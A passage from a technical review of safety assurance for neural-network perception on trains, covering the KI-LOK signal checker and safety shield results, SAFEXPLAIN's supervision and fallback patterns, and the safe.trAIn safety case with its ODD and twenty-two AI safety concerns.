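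The group used simulation for that, at first with error probabilities for the network that they set by hand. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then replaced these guesses with the real network and checker. In each step, the simulator picks a video image that fits the train's position and the state of the signals, and passes it to the network. If the network reports a signal, the checker, when switched on, examines the report before it goes into the model. Then, with a probability of 25%, something in the yard changes; otherwise the train moves on.

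The model can also act as a "safety shield", a set of rules that blocks unsafe movements. The shield uses a map of the signals to discard any detection in a place where no signal stands. If the network detects nothing where the map shows a signal, the train stops in front of that signal.

The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination of shield and checker. A run ended when the situation became dangerous or when the train reached a stop signal or the end of the route. In one variant, the checker examined only "go" signals and accepted every reported stop signal.

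| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance (model units) | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| Off | "Go" signals only | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none |
| Off | All signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| On | Off | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| On | "Go" signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| On | All signals | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

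The unaided network scored 100% because the train hardly moved. In each of the 500 runs, the network soon reported one stop signal that was not there, and the train halted before it came near a real one.

### Why the checker made the train less safe

With the shield alone, 414 of the 500 runs were safe. Adding the full checker reduced the number of safe runs to 315. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It surprised the researchers, who examined individual runs to find the cause.

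The problem arises when a signal changes from Sh1 back to Sh0. The network first correctly reports Sh1, which gives the shield the detection it requires, so the shield lets the train proceed. When the signal returns to Sh0, the network reports this correctly too, but the checker wrongly rejects the report. The change never reaches the control software, and the train passes a stop signal. The shield does not prevent this because a signal has already been detected in the right place.

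Gruteser and colleagues also found that the checker had particular difficulty with correct stop signals. They do not explain why, but the published rules suggest a possible reason. The rules allow the two angles to differ by 20% of their value. This tolerance is 9 degrees for angles around 45 degrees, but almost zero for a nearly horizontal bar. Two outlines at 2 and 4 degrees therefore fail, although both are nearly horizontal. If the code follows the printed rule, it is strictest for the stop signal, which is the only signal whose rejection is dangerous.

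In the table, the checker also appears to reject much more on video than on generated images. On video, correct detections per unit of distance fell by about three quarters when the checker was added to the shield, compared with 9% to 19% in the tests with pasted signs. The comparison is rough because dangerous runs end early and a signal that stays in view is counted many times. Even so, the results on generated images seem to have been a poor predictor of the checker's performance on real footage.

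Letting reported stop signals through unchecked removes most of the harm the checker caused. At 80.4%, this variant is within sampling error of the shield alone, so the checker no longer has a measurable effect, good or bad. The number of false detections stays at about 21,000 when the checker examines only "go" signals, so nearly all of them were false stops. False "go" signals, which the checker was meant to prevent, were apparently too rare in these runs to test it.

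A simple shield alone took the train further and kept it safer than the shield and certified control together. Leuschel and colleagues conclude in their final report that the combination considerably increases the distance the train covers safely, which is true compared with a train that stops after six units.

The absolute figures are of little use for a real yard. In the simulation, signals change very often, the images do not come from continuous rides, and every detection is treated as being the same distance from the train. The group also did not aim for the best possible network because they needed one that makes mistakes. Among the settings in which the train made progress, even the best one ended in danger in about one run in six.

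More generally, safety depends on what the system does after the checker rejects a detection. In the original version of certified control, the car needs a valid certificate to keep driving. The lane-marking checker that Jackson and colleagues built sends a stop command if it receives no certificate for 0.8 seconds. The KI-LOK simulation instead discards a rejected detection and leaves any earlier permission in force. If permission to pass a signal expired unless fresh detections of Sh1 kept confirming it, the train would still stop when the checker wrongly rejected a stop signal. It would also make more needless stops, because the checker also rejects correct detections of "go" signals.

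### From signals to obstacles

This kind of checker cannot recover objects that the network did not report. In the 2023 test, the networks failed to report between 39% and 48% of the signs correctly before the checker removed any. A map can make up for some missed signals because signals stand in fixed places, but it cannot show where a person will step onto the track.

A person's shape also follows no geometric rule like the two segments on a disc. A rule that accepts someone crouching, a cyclist and a child under an umbrella would probably accept a bush too. Leuschel and colleagues think that extending the checker even to the case study's several other signs is unpromising.

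A good rule for people would not be enough, because for obstacles the checker works in the wrong direction. It can only remove detections. Removing a false one saves a needless stop, but removing a correct one creates a missed obstacle. Take a network that misses 1% of people and a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of those it finds, about the lowest share in the tests with generated images. Together they miss

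1 − 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 11%.

Several chances to detect the same person would lower this figure, except for someone the checker rejects in every image. Such a checker could reduce the delays caused by an obstacle detector prone to false alarms, but it cannot help the detector meet a target for missed obstacles.

Further work has not closed this gap. In 2023, Roßbach and Leuschel planned to study obstacle detection with lidar and radar, and in 2025 they still listed other types of objects as future work. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) presents a monitor for networks that interpret camera and lidar data, but it is designed for cars. *Safety Monitoring for Future Train Control Systems* (2026) argues that driverless trains will need additional safety supervision, partly because of their complexity and partly because of security attacks.

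The original lidar certificate is a better model for checking obstacles, since it requires evidence that the way is clear. It needs only a minimum obstacle size, not a definition of a person. This looks feasible in a shunting yard. At 25 km/h and the braking rate of 0.7 m/s² used earlier, a locomotive stops in about 34 m, and points 30 cm apart at that distance are half a degree apart from the sensor. At 120 km/h the stopping distance is 794 m, and the same spacing requires a lidar that resolves about 0.02 degrees and still gets reflections from beyond that distance. A beam that meets only open sky returns nothing, and the checker would treat the gap as a possible obstacle.

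Size alone is also a crude criterion. Jackson and colleagues point out that a paper bag leaves the same gap in the certificate as a falling rock, so a train would brake for both. Tall but very thin objects can go undetected between the points.

The checker must also know which strip of ground has to be clear, and on a curve this is not straight ahead. KI-LOK's second case study worked on a related problem. A network marks the rails in an image, and conventional software isolates the locomotive's own track and calculates the angle of the curve to catch cases where the network has the curve going the wrong way. A clear-track certificate would need a more exact method, because evidence that the neighbouring track is empty does not protect anyone on the locomotive's own track.

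## Safety patterns for deep learning on board: the SAFEXPLAIN railway case

A checker like KI-LOK's needs an explicit rule for the shape of each object, and nobody has such a rule for people. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project, took a more general approach, in which supervising software checks for signs that a network's output is unreliable. If the software finds any, the system falls back to a safe state. The project applied this approach to deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in cars, spacecraft and trains. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated the six-partner project, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025. Ikerlan, a Spanish research centre with expertise in functional safety, was responsible for the railway case.

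The SAFEXPLAIN railway case concerns fully driverless trains. *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) describes neural networks that detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and estimate their positions. Ikerlan set out to check whether a safety pattern for this task is viable. A safety pattern is a reusable arrangement of components with an argument for why it is safe.

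Positions are much harder to estimate on the track than at the doors. Suppose two cameras 1 m apart measure distance by how far an object shifts between their images, with the resolution assumed earlier. At 800 m, the shift is only four or five pixels, so an error of half a pixel changes the estimate by about 90 m. If a train timed its braking by an estimate 90 m too long, it would reach a person on the track at about 40 km/h. For a passenger 4 m from the cameras, the same half-pixel error changes the estimate by a few millimetres.

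How much a safety pattern must achieve depends on the network's role. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project's first 18 months and is published in the EU's CORDIS research database, distinguishes three roles. Machine learning can provide additional safety-related information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or perform the safety function itself. Obstacle detection on a driverless train is at or near the third role, because nothing else on board detects people.

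### The path from the camera to the brakes

SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released its middleware, the software layer that connects the applications to the computer. It supports a supervision block, a decision function, diagnostics and monitoring, and safety control. On a train, these blocks would work together roughly as follows. The network detects people and obstacles in a camera image, and the supervision block checks whether this result may be unreliable. The decision function combines both results using fixed rules to decide whether the train should brake. Diagnostics and monitoring check that the cameras, computer and programs are working, and safety control brings the train to a safe state if they are not.

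The train brakes whenever the network detects a person, regardless of the supervision block's result. If the network detects a clear track, the train keeps going unless the supervision block detects a problem, in which case the train falls back to a safe state. The pattern therefore fails when the network misses a person and the supervision block detects no problem with the image.

In their report to CORDIS, the partners list three reasons to distrust the network's output. First, the input may differ from the training data, as when a network trained only to identify people is given an image of a dog. Second, the network may be unreliable even on input that resembles its training data. Third, the image may contain too little information, for example because objects overlap.

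The second is the hardest to detect. An image of someone crouching on the track in bright daylight may pass every image test, and the only sign of trouble would then be in the network's own behaviour.

### Running the same network several times

One way to look for such signs is to run the network more than once. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that redundancy and diversity can help reconcile neural networks with safety standards. In conventional redundancy, two or three copies of a program process the same input, and any difference between their outputs, even of one bit, indicates a fault.

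This comparison is too strict for a neural network that receives slightly different images, because two correct outputs may differ in the exact position of a box or in the network's confidence. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) therefore compares what the outputs mean. The method alters the input in ways that should not change the correct answer, for instance by adding a little random noise, and checks whether the runs agree on what is there. BSC's software tool *Safexplain DIVRED* does this for images and video.

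Suppose a detector reports a person when its confidence exceeds 0.5. Its confidence is 0.47 on the original image and 0.55 and 0.53 on two altered copies, so two of the three runs detect a person whom the first run alone would have missed. Now suppose the person is lying in a posture that was absent from the training images, and the three runs give 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05. All three miss the person. A little noise can change a borderline result, but it cannot make the model recognize something it has not learned, so the voting design's problem of shared failures is worst here.

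Repeated runs are better suited to hardware faults. A disturbance that flips a bit in memory usually affects only one run, and because the inputs differ, even a permanent chip fault is less likely to corrupt all runs in the same way. The method needs no extra camera or computer, but three runs take about three times the computing. SAFEXPLAIN researchers also worked on ensembles of several neural networks, which can differ in more than their input.

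### Scoring unfamiliar images

A detector for images unlike the training data, called an out-of-distribution detector, gives each image a score and raises a warning if the score exceeds a threshold. There are many ways to compute the score. Europe's Rail's *Whitepaper SafeAI IAM4Rail* (2025) mentions one for a maintenance task, finding dents, cracks and discoloured parts on trains. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images learns to rebuild those well and tends to do worse on anything new. The score is the average squared error over all N pixels:

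score = (1/N) × Σ (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)².

If four pixels have brightness values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is (0 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0) / 4 = 0.025. Other detectors measure how far the main network's internal activity is from its usual activity on training images, and all these detectors need a threshold.

To set the threshold, developers usually score familiar images that they did not use for training and pick a value that only a small share of the scores exceed. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. With scores multiplied by 1,000, familiar scenes average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, unfamiliar scenes average 18 with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a normal distribution. The detector produces one independent score for every ten seconds of travel, and the train stops whenever a score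 exceeds the threshold. The last column uses the 1,050 train hours a day in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes without a warning | Needless stops per train | Needless stops in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 8 an hour | 8,600 a day |
| 16 | 25% | 1 in 2 hours | 510 a day |
| 18 | 50% | 1 in 88 hours | 12 a day |
| 20 | 75% | 1 in 9,700 hours | 1 in 9 days |

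A railway could hardly run with the first two thresholds. Even if it accepted the 38 needless stops a day from the earlier example, the detector would give no warning in more than 40% of unfamiliar scenes. A better detector would separate familiar from unfamiliar scenes more clearly, but the developer would still have to balance false alarms against missed warnings.

The developer also knows much less about the missing warnings than about the needless stops. Ordinary journeys provide plenty of familiar scenes, although only one in 3.5 million exceeds a threshold of 20, which is too rare to measure directly. No representative sample of unfamiliar scenes can be collected, because the detector is supposed to cover what nobody thought of. De Donato lacked suitable datasets for a thesis on detecting unknown objects on rail tracks.

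Averaging over the whole image also makes the score insensitive to small objects. A person 800 m away covers about 27 of the 8 million pixels in a large camera image. Even if the autoencoder got all 27 completely wrong, the scaled score would rise by only 0.003, compared with a standard deviation of 2. Scoring tiles of 100 × 100 pixels separately would raise the effect to 2.7 in the tile with the person, but each image would then have 800 tiles, any of which could trigger a false warning. Fog can even lower the score, because a smooth grey image is easy to reconstruct.

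What matters for safety is how often the warnings coincide with the network's misses. Suppose the network misses 1% of obstacles, and half of these misses occur in unfamiliar scenes. With a threshold of 16, the combined miss rate is

0.5% + 0.25 × 0.5% ≈ 0.63%.

A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reduce the miss rate only to 0.5%, because half of the misses occur in images that resemble the training data. On these assumptions, a real detector would prevent less than half of the misses, but it is still worth having because it covers objects that no test set includes.

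### What the train does when in doubt

A train has a simpler safe state than an aircraft because it can usually stop where it is. At a platform, it can stay there until someone has checked the doors. Stopping is less desirable in a tunnel or on a bridge, where passengers are hard to evacuate, so the fallback must also account for the train's location.

A warning need not lead to a full stop. If the cameras can still be trusted up to 300 m, the train can continue at a speed from which it can stop within that distance. At the braking rate used throughout, this is

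√(2 × 0.7 × 300) ≈ 20.5 m/s, or about 74 km/h.

A false warning is less disruptive if the train slows to 74 km/h instead of stopping, so the developer can choose a lower threshold and catch more unfamiliar scenes. But a train that receives the warning at 120 km/h needs almost 500 m to slow to 74 km/h. Until then, it is going too fast to stop within the 300 m it can see, and a person just beyond that distance is in danger even though the supervision worked as intended. The system must therefore detect gradual changes, such as thickening fog, before they become serious.

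After a train comes to a full stop, someone has to decide whether it may continue. With 510 needless stops a day, remote operators would soon expect every warning to be false, and might release a train that had stopped for a good reason.

### Safety software and neural networks on one computer

The SAFEXPLAIN partners chose NVIDIA's Orin, a compact computer whose ordinary processor cores and graphics processor share memory. The graphics processor is well suited to neural networks, while conventional safety software can run on the ordinary cores. Running both on one computer saves space and power, but a program on one part can slow down a program on another by occupying the memory.

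Safety standards generally require all software on a shared computer to meet the highest integrity level of any program on it, unless developers can show that less critical programs cannot disturb more critical ones. A neural network cannot meet the requirements for a high level, so the pattern depends on separating it from the safety software. The safety software needs its own protected memory and enough reserved computing time. It also needs a "watchdog", a timer that triggers the fallback if no fresh result arrives within a set limit. With a limit of half a second, a train at 120 km/h travels 17 m before the watchdog responds.

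To set the limit sensibly, developers need to know how long the programs can take. They cannot work out the longest possible time on a complex chip exactly, so they measure many runs and estimate the probabilistic worst-case execution time, which a program exceeds only with a very small, stated probability. Two of the project's 2025 papers concern such estimates, and one of them deals with rare groups of slow runs that are easy to overlook in the measurements. For obstacles far down the track, an occasional slow run does little harm, because a delay of 0.2 seconds adds less than 7 m to a stopping distance of 794 m. The danger is a program that hangs permanently, which the watchdog detects.

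The released middleware is a research platform that uses ROS 2, an open-source robotics framework not developed to railway safety standards. A manufacturer could adopt the arrangement of blocks but would need different underlying software.

### Demonstrations and outside review

By March 2024, the partners had moved all three case studies to the Orin computer. For the railway case, Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs of the algorithms, so the project did not need expensive devices. Simulated inputs work well for testing how the blocks interact, for example whether the train brakes when a camera image arrives late. But they provide little evidence of how often a network would miss a person on a real line.

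exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) covers the railway along with cars and aerospace. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun in the camera, that makes a system behave dangerously although nothing is broken. A manufacturer could use such a catalogue as a starting point for micro-ODDs, since it tells testers which conditions to look at.

The project's smaller "Core Demo" addresses an easier railway problem than driverless operation. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), it illustrates a pattern in which AI influences a decision but does not determine it alone, and its railway use is finding anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics. This is easier because the ordinary signalling protections still apply if the detector misses an anomaly, whereas there is no comparable protection when a system misses a person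 on the track.

More is known about the automotive and space demonstrators. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) connects a perception program, a rule-based decision program and a supervisor to a driving simulator. The space company AIKO demonstrated a simulated approach to a satellite, also on an Orin computer. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected every fault the company's engineers introduced: sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model. But the engineers chose these faults themselves, and AIKO doesn't give the number of trials or false warnings.

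The railway case seems to have no public figures for detection rates, false alarms or response times. None of the deliverables and papers listed in CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* has a title or description that suggests it contains such results. Other projects have come closer to real railway operation. The demonstrator in Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) is a train running in mixed traffic between Hengelo and Enschede.

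According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the project planned for certification experts at its partner exida to review its solutions and for subcontracted external experts to assess them independently. The independent assessment matters more because exida helped to build the solutions. In 2024 the partners reported that "relevant entities in the domain", which they did not name, had assessed their safety lifecycle positively. The lifecycle sets out how developers should prepare data, train a network and use it in operation. The project published it as SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex to conventional safety management. A favourable opinion of the lifecycle supports the development process but does not establish whether the railway architecture is safe enough, and no public assessment of the architecture itself appears to exist.

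*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds that assessors still have no standard certification route to apply, and that deployment is the least documented part of the research it surveys.

### Choosing among many architectures

SAFEXPLAIN's blocks can be combined with different sensors, detectors and voters, so a design team soon has more candidate designs than it can examine one by one. Thomas and Jaß (2024), in *Product Line Engineering Applied to Perception System Architectures for Autonomous Trains*, address this problem with product line engineering, a method from manufacturing. A carmaker that offers various engines and gearboxes, for example, describes all the options in one model, together with rules about which options need or exclude each other, and derives individual cars from that model.

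An invented example shows how this narrows the choice for a perception system:

- Four sets of sensors: cameras alone, cameras with lidar, cameras with radar, or all three.
- Three sets of detectors: one network, two networks, or a network and conventional software.
- Four kinds of monitoring: none, an out-of-distribution detector, three repeated runs, or both.
- A map check or no map check.
- A fallback that always stops the train or one that may only slow it down.

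This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 architectures, and the team then adds rules that exclude some of them. A single network must have some kind of monitoring, which removes 16. A train with only cameras must stop when in doubt, because it has no other sensor to rely on while it continues slowly. That removes another 22. If the computer can run a network at most three times per image, two networks cannot each run three times, which removes 28 more and leaves 126.

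The team can compare the remaining candidates by estimated miss rate, needless stops, computing load and cost. It can discard any architecture that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. For example, if adding radar to a design raises its cost without reducing misses or needless stops, the version without radar is preferable. Choosing between fewer misses and fewer needless stops remains a matter of judgement, within the limits set by the safety targets.

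Calculating the miss rate of 126 architectures by hand would be tedious. Dibaei Asl, Fellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Fault Tree Analysis into Model-Based Product Line Engineering*, generate fault trees from models of railway vehicles and their variants, which could automate part of this work. But a generated tree is only as accurate as the probabilities in it, and one that assumes two networks fail independently will rank redundant designs too high. Jaß and Thomas have since studied one such redundant design more closely, according to HTW Berlin's *Publikationen von Philipp Fritz Jaß*. Their 2025 article concerns "N-version" architectures, in which several networks do the same job. It applies them to segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a category such as rail or background.

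## A complete safety argument for a driverless regional train: safe.trAIn

Once a team has chosen an architecture, an assessor still needs an argument that links the claim that the train is safe to individual test reports. The safe.trAIn project aimed to show what such an argument would look like for a driverless regional train. Siemens led the project, which began in January 2022 and was due to last three years, but late test data helped push the end to March 2025. Fraunhofer IKS reports that the consortium had 17 partners and about 23 million euros in funding. The partners included the testing companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, so professional train assessors took part from the start.

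Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report, that the partners wanted to make the procedure for a safety case clear, using a prototype and a simulated railway, and did not aim to demonstrate every necessary property. The prototype had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the passengers. The partners started with detecting people in ideal conditions, because they could draw on data and experience from the car industry, and turned to large obstacles in the second half of the project.

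### Five supports for the argument

Zeller (2025), in the keynote *safe.trAIn*, describes five "pillars" that together carry the safety case:

- **Adapted processes.** Developers extend their usual procedures to cover the weaknesses peculiar to machine learning.
- **Unconventional redundancy.** Different sensors and detectors make up for one another's errors, which keeps the miss rate low.
- **Understanding of cause and effect.** Railway and perception experts check that the system gives the right results for the right reasons.
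- **Testing.** Testers use real and simulated data and follow an accepted coverage criterion.
- **Monitoring in operation.** Because the network's behaviour is less certain than that of conventional software, the operator watches it more closely in service.

The pillars are supposed to compensate for one another's weaknesses. This makes sense when two of them address the same failure, for example when a monitor recognises an object that the tests left out. But a good explanation of how a network detects people doesn't reduce the number of people it misses, and the keynote gives no rule for how much of one pillar can replace how much of another. Zeller raises this doubt himself when he asks "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" on a slide about machine-learning metrics.

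For the third pillar, the project tried two explanation methods. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a network's output. The researchers compared such maps with the true outline of the track, for a network whose job is to mark the track in a camera image. They used intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. If the map covers 10,000 pixels, the track 12,000 and the overlap 8,000, then

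IoU = 8,000 / (10,000 + 12,000 − 8,000) ≈ 0.57.

A low value means that the network also relies on things beside the track. That may be a fault, or it may be reasonable, since a row of overhead-line masts is a good clue to where a track runs.

The other method tests how strongly a human concept, defined by example images, influences a network's decision. For the class "obstacle", the network had learned both "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail", with identical scores. Zeller infers that the class responds to a context the two concepts share. This might be a solid object on rails, which is what the developer wants, or just the rails. One drawback he lists is the lack of guidance on interpreting scores and setting thresholds.

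### Sensors, detectors and fusion

The architecture uses lidar, a camera, satellite positioning and a digital map. Two object detectors use lidar data, one with machine learning and one without. The camera images go to a network that detects people and large objects, and to the track detector. A fusion stage combines the results into one model of the surroundings. The detectors also estimate how uncertain their results are, so that the fusion stage can give less weight to doubtful detections. A further component determines which objects are obstacles, and monitors supervise the whole chain.

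The track detector is as important to safety as the object detectors. If the system detects a person correctly but places them on the neighbouring track, the train doesn't stop.

The benefit of redundancy depends on the fusion rule, which the keynote does not specify. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of people and fail independently. If one detection is enough to stop the train, the pair misses 0.25%. If both detectors have to agree, the pair misses 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, almost twice as many as either detector alone. A rule that weighs uncertain detections has a miss rate between these two, and a detector that is confidently wrong can push it towards the higher one.

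The keynote presents dissimilar data paths as a principle of the architecture, but Röhrig reports that the project considered this concept without implementing it. He also finds it unclear whether the combined components perform better than the individual ones. Outsiders can hardly settle this because Meller and colleagues blurred the detailed architecture diagram in their report for confidentiality.

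### The operating domain and the development loop

The project bases the system's requirements, tests and safety case on the ODD. For this purpose, Fraunhofer developed a taxonomy of railway conditions and a software tool, the ODD Workbench. Fraunhofer IKS says engineers can use the tool to create, manage and visualise an ODD. An entry such as "fog with at least 300 m visibility" leads to a requirement for the detectors, a set of test scenes and a limit for the monitors.

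*Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiss, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to define and maintain such an ODD. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes it as a process that provides several kinds of evidence that the ODD is sufficiently complete and consistent. An ODD would be inconsistent if, for example, it permitted full speed in fog too dense for the cameras. Incompleteness is harder to notice and does more damage. If nobody lists low sun reflected from wet rails, there will be no requirement or test for it, and only a monitor could still detect the problem in service.

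In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) expect developers to keep updating a network throughout a train's life. The train may come across something the network handles badly, its surroundings may change, or a new law may require additional tests. Railway software normally changes only every few months or years, because each new version needs another assessment.

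safe.trAIn uses a process called safe MLOps (machine-learning operations), which links the engineering of the train, the work on data and networks, and the safety assurance. Engineers first specify the ODD and the architecture and analyse the hazards. The data team prepares the images, then trains and verifies the network. Once the network runs together with the conventional software, testers try the combined system in the simulated railway, then with real sensors on the type of computer used on the train, and finally on the line. On the line, the system starts in "shadow mode", in which it processes real scenes without controlling the train. Every stage adds evidence to the safety case. After an independent assessment, the train enters service and collects data for the next round.

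A pipeline automates much of this. It retrains the network, repeats the evaluation and packages the result whenever someone changes the data or the code. The company bridgefield contributed SafAIre, a platform that Engel and Ortmeier (2025) describe in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* as a standardised way to evaluate AI models. Some steps are still manual. For example, experts have to interpret the three-dimensional histograms that one data-quality method produces.

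Assessment is the hardest step to speed up. Röhrig observes that assessors of machine learning spend less time checking whether rules are met and more time judging an individual argument, a task that depends heavily on their expertise. A pipeline can automatically deliver a new network and its test results, but frequent updates are of little use if the assessor needs months to judge each one.

### Twenty-two safety concerns

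The first pillar relies on a method that Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, developed with the driverless train as their example. A safety concern is an "AI-specific" underlying issue that may make a system less safe. The reasoning is that existing standards already deal with ordinary faults, so a developer who deals with every concern closes the gap that machine learning opens. The method has four steps:

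1. A team of AI, railway and safety experts lists the concerns that apply to the system.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals that fit the particular use.
3. For each goal it sets a "verifiable requirement", which the evidence either meets or fails.
4. Developers apply metrics and countermeasures in the appropriate phase of the life cycle until the evidence meets the requirement, and then enter the result in the safety case.

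Some requirements don't involve measurement. To guard against poor design choices, for example, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring a set number of independent experts to review and approve the reasons for each choice.

safe.trAIn ended up with 22 concerns. The table groups them by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Concerns | Life-cycle phase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | System design | The ODD method |
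| Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices | Data and ML life cycle | Reviews and documents |
| Discriminative data bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting | Data preparation | Data-quality metrics |
| Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training and verification | Training curves, robustness tests, explanation methods |
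| Integration issues | Integration with other software | Established software practice |
| AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues | System tests | Tests on the target computer, on test tracks and in shadow mode |
| Inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders | Whole life cycle | Documentation and user manual |
| Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift | Several | Not demonstrated |
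| Concept drift | None | Ruled out as irrelevant |

Seventeen of the 22 concerns therefore have a usable method, which is a good result for a field without an agreed procedure, but the project did not necessarily obtain convincing evidence for all seventeen. The entry for explainability, for example, seems too favorable. Fraunhofer IKS found very few metrics for it at the start of the project, and Röhrig thinks the value of heatmaps such as saliency maps depends heavily on who interprets them.

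Inconsistent labels can affect safety. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the track detector learns from contradictory examples. Schnitzer and colleagues propose giving annotators written guidelines and testing their knowledge of them. Inspectors would check a sample of the labels, and software would look for suspicious ones. The developer would also train the same type of network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones, to measure the effect of the damage.

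### Lack of robustness, from the concern to the test report

The partners recorded the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents a safety case as a tree. Rectangles contain goals, which are claims that may be true or false. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how the goals below support the one above. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols give the context of a goal and the assumptions behind it, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

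The top goal might read "The obstacle detection is acceptably safe within the ODD". The strategy underneath is to go through all the safety concerns, and one of the resulting goals is "Lack of robustness is sufficiently mitigated". A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change. Schnitzer and colleagues work this out for the track detector and arrive at three goals:

- Robustness against deliberate attacks is irrelevant to this use.
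- The detector is sufficiently robust against the adverse conditions in the ODD.
- A search for further weaknesses has found none.

For the second goal, they take a list of conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or drops on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. There are too few real images of these conditions, so the tester alters ordinary ones, for instance by reducing their brightness. This gives a test set Dᵢ for each condition i. The verifiable requirement is

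P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where P is the detector's average IoU and vᵢ a threshold that reflects how likely and how serious the condition is. Suppose the team demands 0.90 in fog and the detector reaches 0.93. The requirement is met, and the test report becomes a circle under the goal. The same result fills a row in the project's table of concerns, next to the phase, the requirement and the metric.

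Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds as symbols because experts have to set them for each use. Some geometry shows how difficult this is. In an image of straight, level track, the rails converge towards the horizon, so the track forms a triangle. If the camera sees the track from 10 m onwards, the part beyond a distance D makes up

(10 / D)²

of the triangle's area. For D = 100 m, this is 1%. A detector that lost the track completely beyond 100 m in fog would still have an IoU of 0.99 and easily pass, although a train at 120 km/h needs to know where its track runs for about 800 m. A separate requirement for each range of distances would solve this particular problem. Schnitzer and colleagues do warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create a false sense of confidence, and they want the expert team to discuss what each result means for the whole system.

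The first goal needs only a written argument that the expert team approves. The project's risk analysis found a negligible likelihood that someone would craft images to deceive the train, and Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers still dispute the benefit of testing for such attacks. This may be right for carefully computed pixel patterns, but they also exclude pictures placed in the scene on the same grounds. That is less convincing, because a poster or a painted wall can confuse a detector unintentionally.

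The third goal is the weakest. Schnitzer and colleagues include it because nobody can be sure that the list of conditions is complete. But the matching requirement only sets a minimum performance on the examples that the search produces, so a detector can pass because a careless search produced easy examples. The result can support the claim that the team searched thoroughly only if someone also evaluates the search.

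### The four concerns without a demonstration

**Synthetic data.** Schnitzer and colleagues have two requirements for the gap between synthetic and real images. One limits the difference in performance to a threshold ε:

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε.

A network can meet this requirement even if its weaknesses differ between the two sets. It might miss 2% of people in each, but those it misses wear dark clothes in the real images and are bending down in the synthetic ones. The difference is then zero, but tests on the synthetic images would not reveal the weakness with dark clothes. Schnitzer and colleagues also consider the comparison insufficient because it depends strongly on which data sets the tester chooses. They therefore also require the network to process both kinds of image in a similar way. To check this, the tester records neuron activity in selected layers for each set and measures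 the distance between the two distributions.

This would catch some cases that the first requirement misses. But a simulator's smoother textures might change the activity without affecting any detection, and a few dozen people in dark clothes hardly alter a distribution over thousands of images. safe.trAIn could not show that it had closed the gap, and Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has shown this.

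The gap also affects other concerns. The robustness test uses artificially altered images, which count as evidence only if a detector reacts to artificial fog as it does to real fog. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the tester has to justify this. Robustness is therefore among the seventeen concerns with a usable method, but that method depends on resolving one of the four concerns without a demonstration. The simulated railway has the same problem.

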